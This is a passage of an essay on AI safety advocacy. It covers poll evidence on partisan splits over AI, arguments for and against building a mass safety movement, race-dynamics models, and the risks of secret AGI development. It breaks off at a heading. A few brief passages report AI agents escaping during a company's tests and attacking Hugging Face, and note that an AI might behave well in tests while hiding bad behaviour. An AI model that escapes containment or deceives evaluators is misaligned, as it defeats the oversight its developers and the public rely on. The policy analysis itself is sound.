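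Some researchers object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings distract from harms such as biased systems and faked videos. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants either read nothing or read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or benefits. They then rated AI's capabilities and how likely and serious various outcomes would be.

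The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected their views of immediate harms. The last column adjusts for testing many hypotheses, which makes some results look significant by chance.

| View of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
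|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| How serious they would be | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| How serious they would be | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it was probably due to chance, since it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

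This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least immediately afterwards. It only partly answers the critics, because a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can work on both. A committee that uses its only hearing to discuss superintelligence can't use it to examine hiring software. Showing that kind of distraction would require records of hearings and research budgets rather than opinion surveys.

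### From a narrow harm to a general rule

Campaigners who take the advice to talk about jobs and children still have to connect those issues to rules for advanced AI. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." In one route that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, public anger about a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide leads legislators to require safety tests, independent audits and liability, which can later apply to catastrophic risks.

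Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a partial precedent. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of content about suicide and self-harm online, and her father became a prominent campaigner for regulation. The act covers far more than suicide and self-harm content, and the regulator can update its codes without a new act of Parliament. But the government had started work on internet safety before her case became widely known, so public anger probably strengthened a law that was already coming.

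California is a less encouraging example. In 2025 its legislature responded to concern about children and concern about catastrophe with separate laws. SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, followed the deaths of teenagers and does not make developers assess catastrophic risks. SB 53 does, and it grew out of the work of Governor Newsom's expert panel.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign can stall at age limits or parental controls. To avoid this, experts have to be involved while legislators are still writing the narrow bill. For example, the bill could let independent evaluators test how a chatbot treats teenagers. Unlike a law that only makes the company check its users' ages, this would create evaluators, rights of access and reporting procedures that a later law could use to test whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

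## Does broad engagement polarise the issue or produce worse policy?

Campaigners who hope to turn anger about chatbots into general safety rules assume they can steer the people they mobilise. Some people who share their worries about advanced AI disagree, and think the attempt will divide the political parties and lead to worse laws.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025, Leicht urged funders and policy organisations to keep away from attempts to build popular support. He argued that most supporters of AI regulation are not thinking about loss of control, so a movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, dislike of technology companies and concern for the environment. He added that it would also need very simple claims.

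Leicht thinks nobody could steer such a movement for long. In his account, people commit to vague ideas and specific demands, and they judge success by whether they win those demands. Leaders who change the demands look like traitors, and the members split. But the demands worth making in AI policy keep changing because the technology does. Leicht thinks a movement built to stop development at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate models above 10^25 training operations, would have had an unworkable central demand by 2025. Safety groups were then asking for measures such as transparency and whistleblower protection, which were easier to win but too dull to mobilise the public.

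A road safety group can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing its purpose, because it can count deaths on the road. Groups trying to reduce the risk of extinction from AI have no comparable measure of progress. Some apparent victories might even make things worse, for instance if a company stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally.

Leicht expects that, without such a measure, the movement will drift towards causes that win votes more easily, such as hostility to large companies. Politicians could then satisfy its demand for regulation with laws that do little for safety, and they would have little reason to attempt harder bills if they expected easy ones to win as much approval.

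Leicht also fears accusations of astroturfing, or passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. Legislators treat a few thousand angry callers as a sign of what millions of quieter voters think. If they learn that an organisation with its own agenda recruited the callers, they may ignore everyone who calls, including people who would have called anyway. He believes senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 partly because the opposition looked genuine. He adds that senior officials in the Trump administration already track where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice they can link to the main funders.

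Finally, Leicht expects experts to lose credibility. Protesters can help moderates, but mostly when the public can tell the two apart, which is harder in AI safety because the groups often share funders. Few people know the field well, so one embarrassing protest might be the only thing a legislator's staff ever hear about the field.

Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that each speak for a particular group on a particular issue. His example is Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Artists could organise over copyright and workers over employment. None of them would have to represent AI safety as a whole, so a mistake by one would do less damage to the others.

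### Leaving it to officials

The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. It raises the concern that public debate would produce a party for safety and a party against it. Advocates could then hardly work with the party against safety, and the party for it would neglect any safety concern that didn't fit its ideology. The post also argues that most people probably won't care about such a strange and distant danger until it does visible harm, which may be too late. Lobbying officials is also quicker than persuading millions of voters, which matters if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

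The post's best examples are biological weapons and asteroids, two risks that officials manage without any popular demand. But no industry profits from asteroid impacts, so no lobbyists oppose the people who track them. The post also cites Biden's executive order and controls on chip exports as policies that owed little to voters, though the order did not last. The author concedes that climate activism has won wide support for acting on a mostly future risk, and that AI became political without much help from safety advocates.

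In 2017 the prevailing view in the field was that only research was useful and that outreach even to elites, such as government officials, should wait, according to Freitas-Groff's blog post *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. People told him that working on AI safety then was like working on climate change in 1900. They reasoned that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was little to ask governments for, and that early regulation might restrain careful developers and leave the field to careless ones.

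Freitas-Groff was only partly persuaded. He thought governments could usefully prepare institutions in advance. He expected confrontational outreach to polarise the issue, but did not expect careful, friendly outreach to do so.

In 2017, people cited the lack of settled policy demands as a reason not to brief ministers. By 2023 experts were briefing them, and Britain's AI institute and the EU's rules for general-purpose models followed. There may have been little to tell ministers in 2017. But Leicht now gives much the same reason for not mobilising voters, and people who wait for policy demands to settle may be too late to organise anyone.

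### Spontaneous and incubated movements

One critic told Leicht that no small group had the right to decide who gets to talk about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht answered that he didn't want to keep anyone out and that democratic engagement with AI was clearly important. He objects to organisations that create popular engagement as a strategy, partly because a backlash against them would hurt people who organised on their own. He also argued that nobody needs to build a movement that is coming anyway.

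The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply. Suppose a mother in Ohio hears a podcast about AI, paid for by a safety non-profit, and starts a group with six neighbours. A year later the group takes a $2,000 grant to hire a hall. Leicht's critics could call the group spontaneous and an industry lobbyist could call it astroturf, but the neighbours' worries are real in either case. A better test is whether the group is open about its funding and whether its members hold the views it expresses. The campaigns Leicht has most reason to fear would still fail that test.

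The moratorium vote is also weaker evidence than Leicht suggests. He notes that PauseAI had joined the campaign against the moratorium, and he thinks this did no harm only because Steve Bannon's supporters contributed far more. Even if he is right, a popular coalition can include an organised safety group and still win.

Leicht argued, using the Brexit campaign as an example, that a movement built on one demand can't easily take up another. A reader replied that much of that coalition has since regrouped behind the same leader, with new demands about migration. Movements can evidently change their demands, but they more often move to larger demands than to more precise ones.

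Laws written by experts can go out of date too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, the figure Leicht gives as an example of an outdated demand. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold. Legislators can include a similar clause in any law, whether specialists or protesters pushed for it.

Experts' credibility seems to have survived the protests so far. Five months after the attack on Sam Altman's house, senators invited METR's president to testify about rogue AI. But the summer's break-ins may have made senators want expert advice enough to overlook the field's reputation.

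Some critics say that warnings about extinction encourage violence. One attack is very little evidence for this, because millions of people have heard such warnings, including from the heads of AI companies. An organised movement might give frightened people something lawful to do, or it might bring together people who make each other angrier, and one case can't show which effect is stronger.

### Have the parties moved apart?

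Polarisation is the alignment of opinion on an issue with party loyalty. If campaigns about AI cause it, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question should be wider after a campaign than before it. The table gives answers to five questions that American pollsters have asked more than once. A positive gap means that Democrats were more worried or more opposed.

| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
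|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 31% | About 46% | About −15 |
| | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Early 2026 | 77% | 53% | +24 |
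| | Summer 2026 | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | Early 2026 | 57% | 39% | +18 |
| | Summer 2026 | 69% | 54% | +15 |

The figures on concern come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, except the Republican figure for 2021, which is an estimate based on the 15-point difference in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Republicans were more worried until 2023, but by June 2025 the gap had closed because Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less so. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between 2021 and 2025, and evidently didn't prevent the parties from converging. But the campaigns of that period were small, and a large one might have a different effect.

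Both sets of answers about confidence come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The parties switched positions on government after the White House changed hands, so the question probably measures trust in the president as much as views on AI. The partisan gap on companies is harder to dismiss. In a ranking of corporate reputations, Axios (2026) also reports that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Opinion of the industry has therefore started to divide along party lines, possibly because its leaders have worked closely with Trump.

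The last two questions come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between its two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Each party's figures could be off by five or six points, so the slight narrowing of the gap between the parties means little. But opposition clearly grew in both parties during the largest popular mobilisation yet against any part of the AI industry. This is the best evidence that mass engagement need not polarise opinion on AI.

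Other polls from the autumn of 2026 found a moderate gap between the parties. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found almost the same split among likely voters in Georgia, where 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans thought the government should do more to regulate AI. These voters were further apart on building more data centres, which 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed.

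The party gap also depends on the danger being asked about. In the ABC poll reported by The Pulse of NH, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems and eliminate many jobs. For human extinction, the shares were 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans, and for greater economic inequality they were 66% and 36%. A movement focused on inequality would therefore start with a party gap of 30 points, nearly twice the gap on extinction. So the drift that Leicht predicts, from safety towards hostility to big companies, could also make AI more partisan.

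Republicans and Democrats differ more over how much they would give up for safety. In a Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that they were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A campaign that describes the danger without addressing the fear of falling behind China may persuade only people who already agree and leave the main disagreement unresolved.

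A larger international study found no association between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI, while people who considered AI risky supported regulation more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. But they combined all seven countries in this analysis and asked about ideology, not party, so the result could hide a split between American parties.

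Some people in both parties also trust neither party on AI. The ABC poll found that 26% of Americans trusted Democrats more, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* describes the partisan divide on AI as smaller than on most other issues.

### The example of climate change

The parties also once agreed about climate change. It became a prominent issue in the United States in 1988. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In the late 1990s, Gallup found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to say the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, roughly three quarters of Democrats said so, and about two in five Republicans did.

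General concern about AI in 2025 looked much like concern about climate change in the late 1990s, though there is already a partisan gap of around 20 points on regulation, four years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the pollsters asked different questions, but it shows that early agreement can disappear within a decade.

The partisan split over climate change widened after the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave politicians a costly policy to argue about, so mass protest is not the obvious cause. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that American news coverage of climate change carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and argued that Republican voters reacted against the Democratic messages. If AI follows the same course, the greatest risk of polarisation will come when Democrats introduce their bills in 2027.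 Advocates could reduce that risk by finding Republican sponsors early. Speaking only to officials would not avoid it, because the officials themselves would be taking sides in public.

### Do people ask for the right things?

The public broadly wants what specialists who worry about advanced AI want. Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. This preference was clear in six of the countries. In China, respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant.

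Respondents with high incomes, high education levels and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than other respondents. They resemble the people officials usually hear from, though they are not AI experts. Keeping the wider public out of the debate would therefore not obviously make policy more cautious.

The mismatch between public concerns and traditional AI safety concerns appears when people organise. Voters in Georgia who opposed more data centres told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that they worried mainly about the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use. None of these concerns depends on what the AI models in the data centres can do. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Environmental and labour groups have many more members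 than AI safety groups, so politicians have more reason to listen to them.

The article makes this point about a bill for a moratorium on new data centres, proposed by Bernie Sanders and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill includes broad export controls to stop development from moving to countries with weaker rules, but Transformer objects that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and does not set out how to reach an international treaty. Barnett's worry about badly designed rules applies to this bill.

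A rule requiring independent audits of frontier models would have quite different effects from a simple ban on building new data centres. The table compares the two.

| Problem | Ban on new data centres | Mandatory audits of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres raise electricity bills | Prevents it | No effect |
| Models already on sale replace workers | No effect | No effect |
| A company releases a model that can help make a biological weapon | May delay it | Can prevent it if auditors find the danger and can block the release |
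| Agents escape during a company's own tests | Little effect, since existing computers keep running | Can prevent it if auditors also check how the company runs its tests |
| A developer abroad trains a dangerous model | No effect, and may encourage it | No effect unless the model is sold in the country |

A construction ban in force during the summer of the attack on Hugging Face would not have stopped it, because OpenAI's agents ran on computers that already existed. An audit just before release would have come too late, because the agents broke out during testing. Auditors would need access much earlier.

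A moratorium on building data centres could still reduce the danger from advanced AI by slowing its development. Suppose a developer doubles its computing power every year by building data centres, and better methods make each computer twice as useful every year. Its effective computing power grows fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years. If construction stops, better methods alone still increase it eightfold in that time. An audit rule would not slow growth unless auditors blocked something. But under a moratorium, the developer could make up part of the loss by moving computers from serving customers to training, and nobody would have to use the extra time to improve safety.

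In his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, Leicht has called even a pause on AI itself "bad policy and worse politics". He also warns that other causes would capture a safety movement, but this is not a strong reason for safety groups to stay out of popular politics, because those causes have already attracted supporters without them. Almost no major AI safety organisation has done any coalition-building, according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a forum post in favour of such work, yet voters still turned against data centres.

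Cooperation would be difficult. The magazine Transformer found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, towns protesting against data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told the magazine that such groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. Safety groups could, for example, support a town's demand that developers pay for new power lines, and ask the town's legislator to support independent audits in return. This would not require residents to believe that AI could cause human extinction, or safety groups to claim that helping the town made the world safer. The arrangement could fail if the power-line law passed first, because residents would then have little reason to keep calling the legislator about audits.

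## Does wider awareness of AI's power slow the race or speed it up?

To convince a town or a legislator that advanced AI is dangerous, a campaigner usually has to explain that it will be powerful. Some listeners will want less of it, but others will want their own side to have it first. If companies and governments mostly conclude that they must hurry, a campaign meant to slow AI development could speed it up.

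Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, described how awareness of AI's power can speed up the race in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). Someone wants to persuade a friend that AI could soon become very powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. They start with the power, because the friend won't care about the danger until he believes AI could be that powerful. The power is also easier to understand. The friend may accept only that first point and set out to help the right country or company build powerful AI before anyone else.

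Karnofsky says the friend has adopted the "competition" frame, in which what matters most is who gets powerful AI first. In the "caution" frame, the worry is that a hurried race could leave everyone worse off, including the winner. Karnofsky saw some truth in both but expected people to overrate competition. He was especially worried about national security officials, because he thought governments cared more about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers that threaten every country. He wrote that he had seen his story come true several times but felt he shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check this claim.

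He was wary of telling people only that AI will be hugely important soon. Telling them only that AI is dangerous is not much better, since "dangerous" suggests "powerful", and people with a vague idea of the danger may stop worrying once developers fix the obvious problems. He preferred to explain how an AI could turn against the people who built it, which makes being the first to build one much less attractive. He also wanted people to understand that an AI might behave well in tests only because it had learned to hide its bad behaviour.

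Karnofsky recommended repeated conversations over viral posts because ideas about advanced AI take time to explain, which is a problem for mass campaigns. Warnings about jobs move more people than warnings about extinction, but a finance minister who hears that AI will soon do most office work may conclude that his country needs more AI.

### A model of competing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race can make developers careless. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

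| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability; when it is large, skill matters more than risk-taking |
| s | A team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

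Suppose two teams with full enmity (e = 1) have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know these numbers. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3. The other team could beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.2. It would then have about an 80% chance of causing a disaster, but it would prefer a small chance of success to losing, because it places no value on a victory by the leader.

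The leader can foresee this, so it lowers its own safety to 0.3, the highest level at which the follower gains nothing by taking the risk. This gives the leader a score of 0.5. The follower could match that only by dropping all precautions, and then its AI would certainly cause a disaster. The leader therefore wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

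Armstrong and his co-authors also compared what happens when the teams know more or less about capabilities. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

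In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. But once teams know their own capability, learning each other's can reduce the risk, as it does in the last row, where enmity and µ are both low.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a one-in-five chance of ending each time. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. A laboratory game can't reproduce a decision that risks millions of lives, but the result suggests that news about a rival's lead can be harmful.

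### Why telling the public is different

The teams in this model already know that AI is valuable and that haste could cause a disaster. They change their behaviour when they learn how capable they and their rivals are. The public isn't one of the teams, and making voters aware that AI may become very powerful doesn't help Google learn how far ahead OpenAI is.

The model also leaves out government. Suppose a law required both teams to keep their safety at 0.8 or higher. The follower could then gain at most 0.2 by cutting corners, which is less than the 0.3 gap between the teams. The leader could take every precaution and still win, so the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to zero. Public awareness could help pass such a law, but the law would have to bind both teams.

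Awareness could also make the race worse by increasing enmity between countries. If Americans come to believe that AI will let one country dominate the world, they may find it much harder to accept China winning. The effect of a public campaign therefore depends partly on whether campaigners describe AI as a danger to everyone or as a prize that a rival might take.

In practice, it is hard to inform voters about AI's capabilities without also informing competing developers. For example, when a company publishes its newest model's test scores for voters, its competitors can read them too.

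### Is racing inevitable?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people often hold back valuable technologies, so an AI race may not be inevitable even if the economics make it seem so. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have also held back from cloning people or altering their genes, which Grace thinks would make them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison.

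These examples show that restraint is possible, but AI is probably a harder case. A country that cloned talented people would wait decades for the benefit, while an AI company can sell a better model this year.

Grace also questions whether AI development is an arms race. In one alternative she describes, two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. A player who builds gives up 1 unit, and one who builds alone takes 10 units from the other if both survive. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units. The table shows a player's average result.

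| | The other builds | The other doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to build if each expects the other to hold back. But with Grace's payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%.

A warning could therefore help a lot if it raised both governments' estimate of the danger from 20% to 50%. Each would no longer choose to race whatever the other did, and both could stop if they trusted each other. But a message about AI's power could have the opposite effect. If it doubled the prize for building alone to 20 units and left the estimated danger unchanged, building alone would be worthwhile up to a 63% chance of disaster. Grace made up her numbers, and extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost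 of a research project. Still, her game shows why Karnofsky wanted people to hear about AI's danger as well as its power.

A country may not have good reason to race even if a rival already is. In another of Grace's models, one side ignores safety, but half of the other side's progress in safety research carries over to it. The careful side does best by putting all its effort into safety, because making the probable winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the research, which a government can't count on.

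Grace also argues that if American leaders would slow down were they not afraid of China, then China could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree. But leaders on both sides would have to take the danger seriously, and few of them can be sure that the other side does.

### Who joined the race after hearing the warnings?

The founding of OpenAI is the clearest example of warnings adding to the race. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Both men had publicly warned about AI's dangers, and that December they helped found OpenAI. Several of its researchers later left to found Anthropic, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the leading AI companies.

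Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, so there might have been a race even without OpenAI. But warnings about AI evidently helped persuade some wealthy investors and experts to build it themselves. An ordinary voter who hears the same warning can't start an AI company. The example therefore counts at least as much against expert advocacy, which seeks out influential people, as against broad public engagement.

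Karnofsky nonetheless thought that efforts to raise awareness had done more good than harm. He imagined that without them, the world would have more time before dangerous AI arrived but almost nobody working on the risks.

Companies can also provoke one another without campaigners' involvement, as when Google saw ChatGPT as a threat to its business. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a company's announcement of a breakthrough pressures competitors to release their own systems quickly, often after shortening their safety evaluations.

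In China, ChatGPT seems to have drawn the public's attention to international competition. *What does the public think about artificial intelligence* (2024) compared 40,618 comments about AI from Chinese social platforms before ChatGPT's release with 73,775 from after it. The researchers used software to group the comments by topic, then classified their content by hand. After the release, people paid more attention to competition between countries and expressed more enthusiasm and more fear.

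This is good evidence that an impressive AI system can make people think about national rivalry. It is weaker evidence about campaigns that warn of AI's dangers, because ChatGPT was a foreign product that showed what AI could do. The comments also don't show that the public pushed China's government to move faster. In 2017, the government had already announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

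### China as a reason not to slow down

President Trump argued for competition the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary, but argued that winning would help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", but said losing America's lead over China would threaten national security.

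Trump doesn't quite fit Karnofsky's story, in which a warning about AI makes someone want to build it sooner. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he called the companies' concerns "a hoax". He had made American dominance in AI official policy in January 2025, before the warnings of 2026. Those warnings didn't persuade him to slow down, but there is little sign that they made him want to go faster.

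Several people who know a lot about AI's power responded differently to Amodei's call. Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated support. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals, and pointed out that a damaging cyberattack could expose AI companies to expensive lawsuits. The company leaders may well have such motives, but they could also sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do it alone, as in Grace's game.

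Amodei called for standards among democracies and for talks with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Greater alarm about AI can evidently lead rivals to cooperate, although the channel doesn't require either country to slow down.

American voters are less preoccupied with China than their leaders are. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults gave high priority to human control of AI, while slightly under half gave high priority to competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher, told the Associated Press that she didn't accept the argument "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

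*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that made voters choose between a careful approach to managing AI's risks, which eight in ten preferred, and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, which two in ten preferred. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question didn't mention the possible downsides of being careful.

Other pollsters mentioned the downsides of caution in their questions. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, but a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Respondents to the Politico poll were split on a similar trade-off. Support for caution is wide but less certain when people have to give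 something up for it.

Many Americans don't think their country leads in AI. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36% believe China is more advanced, 12% believe the United States is, and 33% aren't sure. In the same survey, 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% considered it not too important or not at all important. If people who thought their country was behind always wanted to rush, polls should find more demand for speed than they do.

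None of these polls shows whether learning more about AI's power changes what people want. A researcher could test Karnofsky's worry by giving one group an article about AI's future abilities and another group the same article with an added explanation of how AI could harm the people who build it. If he is right, the first group should be more eager than the second to beat China.

In the early 1980s, the power of nuclear weapons was widely known, and many people responded by demanding fewer of them. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to support disarmament. The American nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time, so supporters didn't have to accept falling behind. The governments didn't adopt the freeze, and historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to the arms treaties that followed. In December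 2026, according to the Associated Press, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the freeze, to halt frontier AI development.

### The danger of secrecy

If news of AI progress makes rivals hurry, developers could try to keep their progress secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think openness would make the race worse. He explained why he changed his mind in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

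Kokotajlo estimated that three to nine months usually passed between a company developing a new capability and announcing it. He expected the delay to grow as AI approached AGI, because company leaders would fear a public backlash and faster competition. Meanwhile, they could use the secret system to automate their own research and build more capable systems.

Only a few dozen people might then check whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. These people would be busy and under pressure to believe that everything was fine, and outside scientists would have no chance to find their mistakes. Even if they were right and the AI obeyed them, they could use it to gain enormous power over everyone else.

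The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from most of Congress, partly because its leaders feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from Soviet spies. Kokotajlo expects something similar with AI, and told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that China could quite plausibly steal a leading American company's model. He also thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcements would make little difference. If so, secrecy would keep information from the public but not from competitors, and would reduce pressure for a law that could make the race safer.

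His argument works better for foreign governments than for other American companies, which are probably worse at spying. A competitor that hadn't known about a breakthrough could still speed up after reading about it. Armstrong and his co-authors also recognised that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need to reach an agreement.

A race also encourages secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make public debate about the risks harder. It also warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. People outside the project would then have little opportunity to object.

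Kokotajlo wants companies to be open within limits. They would keep the models themselves out of terrorists' hands, but let at least ten thousand outside researchers use them under close monitoring. They would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe their systems aren't endangering the public, and let their employees criticise it openly. He admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and that the same small group would still make the final decisions.

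He also proposes that once a company's systems reach certain scores, it should publish how well its best internal models perform. In the model of competing teams, this kind of information can make a race more dangerous. A government could reduce that risk by having companies report the scores confidentially to independent evaluators, while publishing their safety cases and serious incidents. A rival would learn much less about where it stands in the race from an account of how an AI escaped a test than from a table of the AI's abilities. But voters would then have to trust the evaluators to tell them when a secret system had become too dangerous.

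## How well have members of the public handled decisions about technology?

Some people want ordinary citizens, as well as expert evaluators, to help judge when an AI system has become too dangerous. That makes sense only if people without technical training can weigh technical evidence. Governments have asked members of the public to do this for earlier technologies, and since 2023 companies, universities and governments have asked them to do it for AI.

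### Who takes part

Petitions and marches mobilise people who already agree and show how many of them there are. Consulting the public instead means asking people what they think, and the answer may disappoint the organisers. The answer also depends heavily on who turns up.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people holds an open meeting about a proposed laboratory, which 500 of them strongly oppose. If one in five of those opponents attends, and one in a hundred of the other residents, the room will contain 100 strong opponents and 95 other people. A councillor at the meeting would see a majority strongly opposed to the laboratory, although strong opponents make up 5% of the town.

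Organisers can reduce this problem by inviting people at random. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents spend several days hearing evidence and agreeing on recommendations. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, measures participants' opinions without asking them to agree. As *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes it, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the questionnaire again.

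In *GM Foods*, Marchant and Askland (2003) complained that most ways of involving the public either include only a few people, usually from interest groups, or include many people without making sure they are informed. Two earlier disputes about biology provide examples of both.

### The Cambridge review board

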